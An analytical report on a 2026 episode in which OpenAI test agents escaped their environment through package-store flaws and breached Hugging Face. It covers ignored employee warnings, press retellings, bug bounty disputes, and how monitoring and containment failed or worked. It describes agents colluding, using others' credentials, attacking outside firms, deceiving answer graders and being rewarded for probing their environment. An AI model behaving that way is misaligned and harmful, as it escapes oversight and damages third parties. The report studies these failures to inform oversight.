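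Blumenthal and Hawley have proposed a different kind of law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman After New Reporting*, 2026). It would create a programme in the Department of Energy to collect data on incidents such as loss of control, and would require developers to submit information about advanced systems before deploying them. This would give a worried employee an expert government office to approach. But the duty to submit information would probably not have covered a research prototype like IM1.

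Bullock thought the law probably should not protect disclosures to outside safety organisations, though he withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had been right to dismiss the three. There is a good case for his view, since employees can be mistaken about what is dangerous, and leaked details of a model's design could help a rival or a hostile government. But executives had already heard the two employees' warning, and on the employees' account nothing changed until after an accident. The public learned of it only because somebody made an unprotected disclosure. Legislators could reduce the need for such disclosures by protecting those made to approved auditors who are bound to keep secrets, which would include the kind of evaluator Korbak dealt with.

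Bullock wrote before the three published their letter claiming that OpenAI punished them for putting safety first. SB 53 could cover them after all if they had raised a catastrophic risk inside the company and could show that this contributed to their dismissal. What they said to METR or Greenblatt would not count.

### Regulators and governments

State attorneys general could demand documents, and two did so independently of the report. Steve Marshall of Alabama announced a subpoena on August 24, and the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight" in the Hugging Face breach. Earlier that month, he had joined a coalition of states in writing to the company.

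California's subpoena came much closer in time to the report. Rob Bonta announced it on October 1, but the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes it as part of a formal investigation into the breach, one he had made public in September. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, says Bonta wanted more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they posed. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports that Bonta's November lawsuit accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations.

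On September 30, the day after the report, news emerged that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Because the investigation covers both companies, it is unlikely to have started with two emails at one of them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in September that OpenAI's management needed to take responsibility for the agents' hacks. No senior federal official is known to have come closer to addressing the report's subject, but his criticism was about the attacks, not the employees' warnings.

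Neither the White House nor the European Commission is known to have commented on the report, and no state attorney general is known to have publicly addressed the two emails.

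## How the international press presented the report

Outlets in Turkey, South Korea, China, India and Russia retold the report within about a day. No foreign outlet is known to have seen the emails or interviewed the two employees, so these versions add no evidence about what happened at OpenAI. Reuters came closest to independent reporting five weeks later with *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), an investigation of older staff complaints. AsiaOne also carried the investigation.

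Several retellings stated the Times's claims more firmly than the Times had. The clearest examples are *Hız uğruna güvenlikten ödün verildi* (2026), in the Turkish daily Sabah; *OpenAI çalışanlarının güvenlik konusunda yöneticileri uyardığı ancak dikkate alınmadığı iddiası*, from Anadolu Ajansı, Turkey's state news agency; 이's Korean article for Herald Economy; and *Dos empleados de OpenAI alertaron de graves fallas de seguridad, pero fueron ignorados* (2026), from RT en Español, the Spanish service of the Russian state broadcaster.

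| Subject | The Times's English text | A firmer version |
|---|---|---|
| The reporters' access to the emails | Messages "viewed by The New York Times" | The newspaper obtained the emails (이) |
| What the employees did | They worried about poor monitoring | They tried to halt the process (RT en Español) |
| The executives' answer | They "told the employees" that tests had to move quickly | They gave an instruction (Anadolu Ajansı) |
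| New safeguards | None followed, "said the workers" | Executives refused any extra measure (Sabah) |
| The release of the models | Executives wanted it to happen on time | OpenAI pushed ahead with it (이) |
| Outside researchers' findings | OpenAI "initially disregarded" them | OpenAI ignored them (이) |

### Turkey

Sabah says in its headline that security was compromised for speed, and asks how OpenAI's AI got out of control. Its most important change to the Times report is in the text, where it says executives refused a measure. The Times did not report that the employees had proposed one. The workers said that no new protocols followed, which would also be true if executives had promised to look into the matter and then forgotten. Sabah also omits its source, and so presents a claim by the workers who sent the warning as a fact about what their managers decided.

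Sabah prints OpenAI's reply, from an unnamed spokesperson. It keeps the admission that the company had to move faster but omits the assurances about internal channels. In its version, the spokesperson says the need for speed has become clear in light of these events, a phrase found in neither Chinese translation. If Sabah added that phrase, it turned a general remark into something close to an admission about the incidents.

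Sabah then adds its own conclusion that OpenAI's recent crises showed how justified the warnings had been, while the Times said only that the attacks came later. Sabah does not name Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, and misleadingly calls it a rival AI company. It also reports unauthorised access to the websites of dozens of organisations, while the Times counted about a dozen incidents, including failed attempts, though the two figures may measure different things.

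Anadolu Ajansı was more careful in its headline, which calls the story an allegation. It was less careful in the text, where it cites the emails as the source for both the warning and the executives' failure to heed it. Emails could show that employees wrote and executives answered, but not everything OpenAI did afterwards. The agency does attribute the claim about missing protocols to the workers. It also writes that OpenAI gave security too little priority, which is milder than the Times's wording that the company "did not prioritize security", but it omits that this was the judgement of employees and independent researchers.

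The agency also added background from OpenAI's August account of the breach, including IM1's role and the 14 stolen credentials. This helps readers who have never heard of Hugging Face, but it also makes the emails look like a warning about that breach, when the employees were probably writing about OpenAI's tests in general. The web version contains no reply from OpenAI. Anadolu Ajansı notes that it shortens stories for its website, so the version sent to subscribers may have included one.

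The two Turkish articles differ so much in tone that neither could stand for how Turkey received the report.

### South Korea, Japan and China

Herald Economy phrases the executives' dismissal of the warnings as a question in its headline and prints OpenAI's reply directly below. Unlike the other articles, it therefore gives readers the company's side before the details of the accusation.

The article makes stronger claims than its headline. It puts the executives' answer in quotation marks, although the Times had only paraphrased it, so Korean readers could think they were reading a line from an email. It also says the Times obtained the emails, which overstates the paper's access, since a reporter can view messages on a source's screen without getting a copy. And it says OpenAI released the models the employees had worried about, which the Times did not say. Some of these changes may have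 come from Yonhap, the South Korean news agency on which the article relies.

The other half of the headline quotes the Times as saying that OpenAI is the worst offender. In the fuller Chinese versions, the reporters limit the comparison to *known* cases of worrying behaviour and add that experts consider some of OpenAI's cases the most disturbing. A company may have fewer known cases because its models are safer, because outsiders have examined them less closely, or because it has disclosed less.

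This article ends with a Bloomberg story that OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, up from the $1.2 trillion reported two weeks earlier. The talks have no known connection with the emails, but they indicate how much money depends on OpenAI's progress.

The Japanese technology site Gigazine wrote that OpenAI had repeatedly ignored warnings, and another outlet also referred to repeated warnings from staff and researchers. The longer versions of the report partly support this. In them, two employees describe months of staff concerns, but they accuse OpenAI of acting too slowly on some of them, not of ignoring them all. The Times describes only one exchange with executives in any detail, the one about monitoring.

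The two Chinese articles include much more of the original report. Both 凤凰网 and 杨 attribute the claim that protocols were missing to the workers, and both include OpenAI's reply, the outside researchers' complaints and similar incidents at Google, Meta and Anthropic. Neither adds its own reporting. 杨 worked from a version on another Chinese technology site, IT Home.

Their headlines are almost identical, and both say that executives "chose" to ignore the warnings. The Times wrote "ignored", which could also describe managers who never read them. "Chose" fits the reported exchange reasonably well, since the executives answered and gave a reason. 凤凰网 goes further in a subheading, stating as fact that OpenAI does not take security seriously, a judgement the Times attributed to its sources.

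The two translations differ in tone and content, even if both translators meant to be faithful. Stuckey's remark about how far Hacktron's researchers had gone sounds contemptuous in 凤凰网 and regretful in 杨, though both versions could come from an English word such as "sad". 杨 also writes that OpenAI's own staff had classed the models' behaviour as worrying, which would be an admission by the company. 凤凰网 includes no such statement.

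### Reprints in India and Singapore

The Indian newspaper Business Standard reprinted the Times's first six paragraphs and stopped before OpenAI's reply. Its wording is therefore more accurate than Sabah's, but its readers learned less about the company's response.

The Indian broadcaster NDTV wrote its own headline, *OpenAI Employees Warned Of Security Gaps, Company Ignored Them* (2026). The full headline ends with the word "Report", which signals that the claim comes from another publication. "Security gaps" slightly distorts the employees' complaint, because it suggests that they had found specific weaknesses in OpenAI's security. They had complained that nobody was watching the tests properly. NDTV's photo caption is more accurate, describing concerns about how the company tested its models.

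The Straits Times, a Singapore newspaper, republished the article under the reporters' names with an AI-generated summary at the top. According to the summary, the employees' concerns "were ignored to meet release deadlines", whereas in the article executives reportedly gave the release date only as their reason for moving the tests along quickly. The summary describes OpenAI's response as something the company "now claims".

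### RT and a Brazilian version

RT en Español changed the story the most. It described an attempt to halt the process, which is a much stronger act than the request for better monitoring that the Times reported, since an employee who asks for better monitoring may want the test to continue. RT also wrote that OpenAI put commercial launch dates above any oversight protocol, which would mean the company was willing to give up every safeguard. The Times reported only that executives added no safeguards after this warning.

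RT also calls the company's conduct negligence and says it ended in attacks on Hugging Face and on the websites of the Education Department, the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. This overstates what happened at the government sites, where OpenAI had reported only access to public information and one failed attempt.

RT's account of who was responsible is even less reliable. RT en Español omits Stuckey, whom the Times's sources named alongside Brockman, and says the same sources accused OpenAI's leadership, including Altman, of leaving vital parts of its AI unprotected. It then presents the outside researchers' discoveries as corroboration, but those researchers found flaws in OpenAI's software and had no way of knowing how executives had answered an email about tests.

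A Brazilian version, *OpenAI ignorou funcionários que avisaram sobre riscos de segurança* (Costa, 2026), published by the AI news site VC I.A., was more restrained about cause and effect. Its headline states as fact that OpenAI ignored its employees, but the summary below it reports the executives' answer about moving quickly and adds that a series of incidents has since come to light, without saying that one led to the other.

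### One word for safety and security

The Times wrote that OpenAI "did not prioritize security" and that the attacks had set off a debate about "A.I. safety". Anadolu Ajansı and 凤凰网 each use one word in both sentences, Turkish *güvenlik* and Chinese *anquan*, so the distinction between security and safety is lost. RT and VC I.A. lose it too, because Spanish *seguridad* and Portuguese *segurança* are just as broad.

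The distinction between security and safety matters because a company could leave its staff messages exposed, as Hacktron found at OpenAI, and still train models that behave well. Guarding those messages closely would not stop it from training models that break into other people's computers. When one word covers both security and safety, readers can easily mistake the exposed messages for evidence that the models are dangerous. Turkish and Chinese have longer terms that mean only cybersecurity, but these would not fit the two employees' complaint, which also concerned safety.

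The broader Chinese word also makes OpenAI's reply seem more relevant than it may have been in English, because the charge and the reply both use it. The Straits Times summary says the company professed its commitment to "safety", which matches the Korean version. If Pusateri used that word, he answered a charge about security with an assurance about safety.

Korean has separate words for security (*boan*) and safety (*anjeon*). 이 used the word for safety to translate "to secure the models", which makes the employees' worry sound more like one about the models' behaviour. Outlets also read the grammar of that sentence differently. Anadolu Ajansı took securing the models to be a purpose of the tests, while 이 and RT en Español took it to be a purpose of the monitoring.

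### Whether OpenAI put speed before security

Others had suggested before Sabah that OpenAI traded security for speed. Marcus subtitled his post "They raced ahead, anyway" on the day the Times report was published. The Times mentions speed in its third paragraph, though not in its headline, and the executives' reported answer is the best evidence for the idea. That answer makes most sense if the executives thought that dealing with the monitoring problem would slow them down. The description is fair for this one decision, provided that the paraphrase of their answer is accurate and leaves out nothing important.

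A manager can insist on a release date without thinking about competitors, so insisting on one doesn't show that OpenAI was racing them. The Times's evidence on competition comes mainly from Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the AI security company Abundant Security. In the Chinese versions, Saxe says that OpenAI's security is about what one would expect from a laboratory that grew very quickly over four years and cared more about beating its rivals than about protecting its own systems. Saxe knows the field, but he is not described in either version as having worked at OpenAI or seen the emails. His remark is an outsider's explanation for the company's weak defences.

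The rest of the article provides better evidence of poor security than of haste. Wardle's complaints about the bug bounty program do not show that the company was rushing a release, since a staff shortage or poor management of the program could explain the delay he met. Mohan Pedhapati, a Hacktron researcher, criticised OpenAI for still relying on other companies' software for critical systems, as a start-up would. OpenAI may do this because it grew rapidly, or because it reasonably believes that a specialist supplier would run the software better.

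A fair headline would therefore have been "OpenAI put its schedule ahead of a warning about monitoring". Sabah's headline is broader because it blames haste for OpenAI's security problems in general. Sabah then asks how the AI got out of control, which implies that haste caused the breach. The Times did not say that.

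## Did OpenAI ignore the warnings?

OpenAI and its critics disagree first about whether the company ignored its staff. "Ignored" could mean that executives never answered the warnings, which would suggest that the company's channels for complaints don't work, a problem better procedures could fix. It could mean that executives answered and declined to do anything, a decision that somebody at OpenAI would have to defend. Or it could mean that they agreed with a warning and acted too late, which could simply mean that the company had too few people for the job.

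Executives answered the two emails about monitoring. Their reply appears two paragraphs after the sentence "They were ignored" in the English text carried by Business Standard. The headline is therefore slightly wrong to say that OpenAI ignored its employees. It is more defensible if it means that OpenAI saw their warning and went ahead anyway.

The emails best fit a refusal. The executives reportedly answered by citing the release schedule, and the workers say no new protocols followed. A reply about the schedule makes more sense if the workers seemed to want something that would take time than if they had only made a passing comment. However, the published text describes a worry and mentions no specific request, so strictly there may have been nothing to refuse.

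The refusal might also have been temporary. Executives may have wanted to finish the test first and improve monitoring later, and in August OpenAI did announce continuous monitoring of its research models. If the emails prompted that work, it would be fairer to say that OpenAI acted too late than that it refused. But OpenAI gave other reasons for the August measures and has never credited the employees. On the evidence so far, executives rejected the warning and the company changed course after the breach.

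The two employees were vaguer about other questions from staff, saying that OpenAI ignored them or was slow to answer, but not how often each happened. According to 凤凰网, the Times saw messages in which staff also asked about weaknesses in OpenAI's security software, but only the two employees describe how the company responded.

OpenAI has admitted that it could have responded earlier to the technical alarms of May and June, so its response to them is the clearest case of acting too late. But nothing published shows that the executives who answered the emails also saw the alarms.

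Joshua Saxe connected OpenAI's weak security with its rapid growth. That growth could also explain some of the delays, because a warning can get lost in a fast-growing company without anyone deciding to reject it. Saxe's other explanation, that OpenAI put competition first, suggests that the company made a choice.

### Hacktron's route into OpenAI

The two cases with outside researchers are easier to check because the researchers spoke under their own names and some of the dates are public. Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini of Hacktron began looking at OpenAI on July 23, two days after the company admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026) summarises the researchers' published technical account and the Wall Street Journal article that first reported the case.

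The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to combine two flaws. One was in OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on software from another company, Discourse. The forum processed some uploaded images with outdated software, and a specially prepared image could make the forum's server run an attacker's commands. The other flaw, in OpenAI's own sign-on system, let the researchers move from a forum member's session to that person's accounts for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Some of the forum's active members were OpenAI employees.

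An employee's account could be connected to other services, including Slack, Outlook and GitHub, where programmers store and share code. To show how far their access went while avoiding confidential material, the researchers used one employee's Codex account to propose a harmless change to OpenAI's main private code repository. They then stopped and updated their report to the company. According to The Hacker News, a cybersecurity news site, they reached the repository less than 72 hours after they first looked.

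OpenAI responded to the researchers with hostility. Stuckey posted his scornful message about them in a Slack channel that OpenAI shared with Hacktron, and Pedhapati told the Times that the team felt OpenAI was simply angry with them. Stuckey's message is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's published policy, in which it says it values "the input of hackers acting in good faith".

Stuckey was scornful but may have had a reasonable objection. Companies that pay for bug reports usually want researchers to prove a flaw with as little intrusion as possible, and Hacktron had taken over several employees' accounts. OpenAI's bug bounty program also did not cover tests of the forum software. When the company paid the $6,500 on September 1, it said the award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse". Still, the researchers learned how serious the sign-on flaw was by going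 beyond the forum. If they had stopped there, OpenAI could have treated the problem as one for Discourse to fix.

The fix came much faster than the apology or the payment. Hacktron says OpenAI confirmed it about 14 hours after the report. It is unclear whether that means the first report or the updated one, but the whole operation was so short that the two were at most about three days apart.

Hacktron's account supports Drew Pusateri's claim that OpenAI acts immediately on flaws that outsiders report, and it is especially good evidence because OpenAI had annoyed the researchers. It also weakens the Times's general statement that the company "initially disregarded" outside researchers. OpenAI may have treated Hacktron badly, but it did not disregard the flaw for long. Pusateri later thanked the researchers for getting in touch.

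OpenAI eventually went further than an apology. On November 6 it announced that it would work with Hacktron to test how securely its systems connect to outside services (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services*, 2026). Hacktron had got in through such a connection. The announcement came more than five weeks after the Times report, so it is better evidence of how OpenAI wanted to treat the firm by then than of its first reaction in July.

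### Objective-See's delayed report

The Objective-See Foundation's case supports the critics better. The flaw was serious. 凤凰网 reports that an attacker could use it to read a person's ChatGPT conversations and to interact with their browser session without their knowledge.

Patrick Wardle had to use his personal contacts to get the foundation's report to the engineers who could fix the flaw. This time Stuckey helped to solve the problem. The weak point was apparently the stage where somebody sorts and assigns incoming reports. Wardle told the Times that a company with security at its core would have a more mature process.

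There may be an innocent explanation. Bug bounty programs receive many worthless reports, and AI has made such reports easier to write, so a serious one can wait a long time for review. But an attacker could exploit the flaw in the meantime, and most researchers have no friends at OpenAI who could get their report reviewed sooner.

The delay was probably short. Wardle's team reported the flaw in September, and by September 29 OpenAI had fixed it and acknowledged it in public release notes, without giving details. OpenAI took longer over another outside report, which the security firm BeyondTrust made in December 2025. That flaw let an attacker hide commands in the name of a GitHub branch (a separate version of a project's code) and steal the token that Codex uses to log in. The Hacker News (2026) reported in March that OpenAI had patched it by February 5, seven weeks after learning of it.

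| Who reported the flaw | When OpenAI heard | When OpenAI had repaired it | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondTrust | December 16, 2025 | By February 5, 2026 | Not reported |
| Hacktron | Late July 2026 | About 14 hours after the report, according to Hacktron | $6,500 |
| Objective-See Foundation | September 2026 | By September 29, 2026 | $500 |

Seven weeks is not unusually slow, since researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. But it is hard to call that immediate unless Pusateri meant that OpenAI starts work at once. Three cases are too few to measure the company's usual speed, and cases that frustrated someone are more likely to reach a newspaper.

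OpenAI employees told the Times that the company was still receiving warnings from hackers about flaws it had not repaired, and that more such problems might become public. If so, OpenAI had a backlog when Pusateri made the claim, which is a broader reason to doubt it. OpenAI could still have repaired the worst flaws promptly, so it matters how serious the remaining ones were and how long they had gone unrepaired.

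The rewards are weaker evidence than the dates. When the program began, its minimum payment was $200, according to Fortune (2023). eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025) reports that the maximum was $20,000 until OpenAI raised it to $100,000 in March 2025. Wardle's $500 was therefore close to the bottom of the scale. He expected other companies would have paid more. OpenAI may have rated the flaw as minor because an attacker first had to break into the victim's device. A small reward shows how severe OpenAI thought the flaw was, but not whether it ignored the report.

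*OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since raised its maximum bug bounty to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws. Higher rewards may attract more researchers, whose reports would lengthen the queue unless OpenAI also hires more people to read them.

### Years of complaints about secrecy

The November 3 Reuters investigation covers a much longer period, since its five sources described complaints from before ChatGPT's launch. According to the version carried by AsiaOne, staff took their concerns to top leaders and the board.

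These employees also got a hearing, so "ignored" cannot mean that OpenAI never responded to them. OpenAI eventually did some of what they wanted. The company and one of the five say it has restricted access to sensitive work, and in August it moved engineers to security. If the complaints began before ChatGPT, the August move came nearly four years later. "Too late" is probably the best description of this history, though OpenAI may have made smaller improvements in between that the five did not mention or know about.

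Their main worry was that outsiders, including foreign governments, could easily obtain OpenAI's secrets. The company kept most of its code in a single repository, known as a monorepo, so anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. It also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. The sources said that the monorepo was so dense and complicated that it may once have put off intruders, but that AI agents can now search that much material.

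OpenAI disputed part of this. It told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo does not contain all its code or the model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The researchers in the Hacktron case reached the monorepo. The Express Tribune describes it as housing the core source code for all of OpenAI's AI systems, which the company's answer contradicts. If OpenAI's account is accurate, an intruder there could still have learned a great deal but could not have copied a finished model.

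An alleged case of spying prompted the article. On October 13 the Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who worked as an engineer at OpenAI, and accused him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he also used an internal AI tool to look up documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters, and no court has yet ruled on the charge.

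Elana Widmann, the OpenAI spokesperson, replied that OpenAI was one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invested heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. She said the company's recent actions showed its security programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". That fairly describes finding the device, but Reuters had asked about years of complaints and the view that management had not acted on them. Widmann answered by describing what OpenAI was doing now. In the remarks Reuters published, she did not deny that staff had warned the leadership or say how the leadership had responded.

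OpenAI has faced a similar complaint before. Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system* describes how a hacker got into an internal discussion forum in 2023 and took details of the company's AI designs. OpenAI told its staff and board, but not the public or the FBI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's long-term risk team, later warned the board that the company was doing too little to keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He has said the warning was one reason, which the company denies.

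Almost all of these complaints are about keeping secrets from people, but the two employees who emailed executives about monitoring were worried that nobody was watching the models properly. Stricter limits on access to code would not have helped the on-call staff see what the agents were doing in June, and software that reads a model's reasoning would not have found a recording device. OpenAI could have handled one problem well and neglected the other, so complaints about spies do not confirm that executives dismissed a warning about tests.

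The two problems overlap once an agent gets into the company's network, as happened in July. Tighter limits on each account's access might have reduced the number of secrets the agents could read. The older complaints about wide access are therefore now relevant to safety too, although the people who made them before ChatGPT were probably thinking of human thieves.

The outside researchers' cases also mostly concern security. Together with the Reuters investigation, they make it easier to believe that OpenAI responded quickly when the right engineers learned of a flaw and slowly when a warning called for a change of priorities, as the emails about monitoring did.

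### What would settle the question

OpenAI or the employees could settle most of this question by publishing the emails with their dates and recipients. The emails would show whether the employees asked for a particular measure, such as monitoring software on every test, or only described a worry. The full reply matters just as much. If an executive wrote that better monitoring would follow the release, the fair criticism would be that it came too late. If the reply mentioned only the schedule, "refused" would be accurate. Later messages could show whether the employees raised the issue again and whether anyone replied.

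OpenAI's technical records could show whether the employees were right that no new protocols followed. The company should be able to tell when it switched on monitoring for each kind of test and who asked for it. If any team made a change shortly after the emails, then the employees were mistaken or knew only part of what happened.

Checking Pusateri's point about internal channels would require different records. OpenAI could publish, without identifying anyone, how many concerns staff raised in a year, how long it took to answer each one and how many led to a change. Some of these records should already exist, because SB 53 requires an anonymous reporting channel. They might not include the two employees' concerns, because the two wrote directly to executives. Similarly, the bug bounty program's records could show whether Wardle's wait was typical.

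Minutes of the board and its Safety and Security Committee would show whether the warning reached the directors. They could also show whether directors discussed monitoring before July without knowing that employees had complained about it. If the minutes don't mention the subject, that would suggest executives kept the warning to themselves, though minutes are often brief and directors sometimes hear things informally.

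OpenAI has little reason to release any of this while California is suing it, so the answers may have to come from executives questioned under oath in that case.

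## Would heeding the warnings have prevented the breach, and is the problem OpenAI's alone?

OpenAI's executives may have been wrong to dismiss the two employees' emails even if heeding them would not have stopped the breach. The employees complained about monitoring, which helps staff notice and stop a model that has escaped its test environment or is trying to, but does not itself contain the model. Whether heeding the emails could have protected Hugging Face therefore depends mostly on how soon staff would have noticed the agents and how they would have responded.

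### Keeping the agents in

The agents got out through flaws in the package store that OpenAI did not know about. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the environment beforehand. Someone watching the agents could have seen them looking for a way out, but could not have fixed flaws that nobody had found yet.

Other precautions might have contained the models. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that some experts wanted companies to run such tests on "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to outside networks. OpenAI had chosen a compromise because its models needed to install software. It could probably have copied the necessary packages onto a closed system before each test, though this would have been less convenient.

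OpenAI could also have kept some of the protections it gives its public models. In experiments after the breach, the standard ChatGPT set-up and instructions reduced a model's likelihood of breaking into infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of up to 100 or more. A filter that refuses to hack would prevent the test from measuring the model's full ability, but an instruction to leave outside systems alone would not necessarily do so. Even so, a hundredfold reduction would not have made the test safe. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, and it took only one to find the Hugging Face credentials and share them.

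The tasks made the problem worse. ExploitGym says that some of its tasks may be impossible, and OpenAI found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to join the message board. OpenAI could have set a lower limit on how long they worked, but it would then have learned less about what the models could do with unlimited time.

None of these precautions is a form of monitoring, and none appears in any published version of the emails. Executives might have adopted one or two if they had reviewed how the company ran its tests in response to the emails, but if they had only added monitors, the agents could still have found the same flaws.

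### Noticing that they had got out

OpenAI noticed the three escapes it has described in most detail at very different speeds.

| Agents got online, in 2026 | When OpenAI noticed | When OpenAI acted to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Around the same time, but leaders did not grasp what it meant | July 5, by taking the package store offline |
| July 8 | July 19 | July 19–20, by ending the tests |
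| September 20 | Within 15 minutes | About two and a half hours later |

With the May escape, the delay came mostly after detection. An internal team had seen agents online, but the store stayed in use for another 40 days. In July, nobody at OpenAI noticed for 11 days. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI still did not know that the hackers were its own models, and it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether they had reached OpenAI's data.

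OpenAI already had monitoring software but was not running it on these tests, so the employees' complaint seems justified. Extending the monitoring would have required money, computing power and staff time, but no new technology.

The best evidence that this would have worked is OpenAI's own estimate that its late-August system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. No outside investigator is known to have tested it. Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI to examine only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, so its review did not cover whether the monitoring was adequate. CrowdStrike checked the key findings, but OpenAI does not say whether the estimate was one of them. The employees probably wrote their warnings in the spring, and a monitor built then would have lacked the adjustments OpenAI made after studying the breach.

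On the other hand, the agents were not hard to catch. They tried to deceive the software that marked their answers, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers, and no attempt it found altered the logs that its monitors read. The agents also wrote openly about attacking other companies, which a cruder monitor might well have flagged.

An alert a day ahead would probably have been early enough for Hugging Face. The agents found the 14 credentials on the morning of July 10, Universal Time, and extracted the first secrets from Hugging Face's servers about 19 hours later. The alert might have been too late for the Modal customer, whose application the agents had broken into on July 9.

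The alert would have helped only if staff acted on it, and the on-call staff had let a test continue after the June alarm. Since August, OpenAI has expected staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule might have mattered as much in June as any new software. It is unclear from the known accounts of the emails whether the employees asked for such a rule.

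Stopping a single test would not have been enough either. When OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, agents were online again minutes after midnight. To protect Hugging Face, someone would have had to recognise that the agents were cooperating and halt the whole series until the company understood why. Even when OpenAI tried to shut down everything related to IM1, on July 29 it found another version from the same family still running, nine days after it had connected its agents with the breach.

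### The chances OpenAI missed in May

The most plausible way monitoring could have prevented an escape was by catching an earlier attempt that OpenAI's technical account describes. On May 8, an agent in training tried and failed to reach the internet through the package store, 18 days before others succeeded. If a monitor had flagged the failed attempt and staff had treated it as serious, they might have secured the store before anything got out.

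On May 13, another agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for a file it needed. On May 26, agents in a separate training run found six such credentials and used them to create material on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July breach. But the activity showed, nearly two months before the breach, that the company's agents would use other people's credentials on the platform they later attacked.

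Catching this behaviour in training could also have changed the model. Sabin notes that OpenAI sometimes rewarded models that got their answers by breaking into parts of their environment. The company later found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to IM1. If staff had seen the trend at the time, they could have stopped rewarding the probing, and IM1 might have gone into the July tests less inclined to break out.

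OpenAI's monitors covered many of its large training runs, but the company does not say whether they covered these. If they did, either they missed the behaviour or nobody acted on what they found, and more monitoring of tests would have helped less than the employees hoped. The dates also matter, because an email sent in March would have given executives time to act before any of this happened, while one sent in late May would have left them only the weeks before July.

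### Why the new safeguards failed in September

By September OpenAI had put in place much of what the employees apparently wanted, and an agent still reached the internet. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. The safety case also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt to reach the live internet.

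The first assumption was wrong, but the second held for this agent, because an alert went out within 15 minutes. According to TechSpot, the run should then have shut down automatically but did not, and somebody had to stop it by hand.

OpenAI's monitors may have missed other cases. If any of the earlier connections OpenAI's review found were made after the August improvements, the second assumption was also wrong. Kahn adds that Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not answered Fortune's questions about this when the article appeared. If Transluce is right, either the monitors missed the attempt or OpenAI had not yet disclosed it.

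Kahn concludes that the August measures were insufficient, which is true of the test environment. But the September case also supports the two employees. No intrusion is known to have resulted from that escape, and OpenAI learned of it from its own alarm, not from a victim. A response as slow as September's would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took 19 hours to get from the credentials to Hugging Face's secrets, though faster models will leave less time.

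People in the industry disagree about how far this can improve. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an Axios article published three days before the report, writes that some at OpenAI regarded the Hugging Face breach as a one-off, citing better controls and the unusual testing of an unreleased model. Other executives and researchers had limited confidence that companies could prevent all such behaviour, because companies would have to anticipate every route a persistent model might try. That is a good reason not to rely on containment alone, but it applies less to monitoring, because staff can notice an agent somewhere it should not be without having foreseen how it got there.

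Heeding the warning would therefore probably not have kept every agent inside. But it could plausibly have prevented or shortened the attack on Hugging Face if OpenAI had extended its monitoring to the tests by early July and told responders to stop when in doubt. Delaying the spring tests without using the time to improve monitoring would have achieved very little.

### What happened at Anthropic, Meta and Google

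Anthropic's models also attacked outsiders during tests, and its staff, like OpenAI's, failed to notice at first. The report mentions similar disclosures by Google, Meta and Anthropic, but 凤凰网 gives no details.

| Company | Known intrusions or attempts | Cause | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About a dozen in the report; dozens of unauthorised actions by Kahn's count | Agents broke out of test environments, or hacked websites while collecting data | From Hugging Face, Transluce and other researchers, governments and OpenAI itself |
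| Anthropic | Three intrusions into outside organisations; one attempted manipulation of a software developer | A contractor's mistake in the three intrusions | From Anthropic on July 30; from the British government for the attempt |
| Meta | One intrusion into an outside company | The same contractor's mistake | From Meta in early August |
| Google | Number not given in the report | Not given | From Google, according to the report |

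The contractor was Irregular, a company that helps AI developers run security tests. Meta told one of its models to hack a fictitious company inside a test environment. The environment should have had no internet access, but Irregular had set it up incorrectly, and the model broke into a real company whose website used the same name. Anthropic said the same misconfiguration caused all three of its own cases. Irregular says it has resolved the problem and is developing standards for testing models safely.

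Unlike OpenAI's models, these models did not have to overcome a barrier to get online. Journalists who wrote that Anthropic's models "escaped" made the cases sound more alike than they were. Meta's model may even have mistaken the system it attacked for its assigned target, which would make its behaviour more an error than a decision to leave the task. OpenAI's agents knew that Hugging Face was an outside company, and some wrote that attacking it was probably unauthorised.

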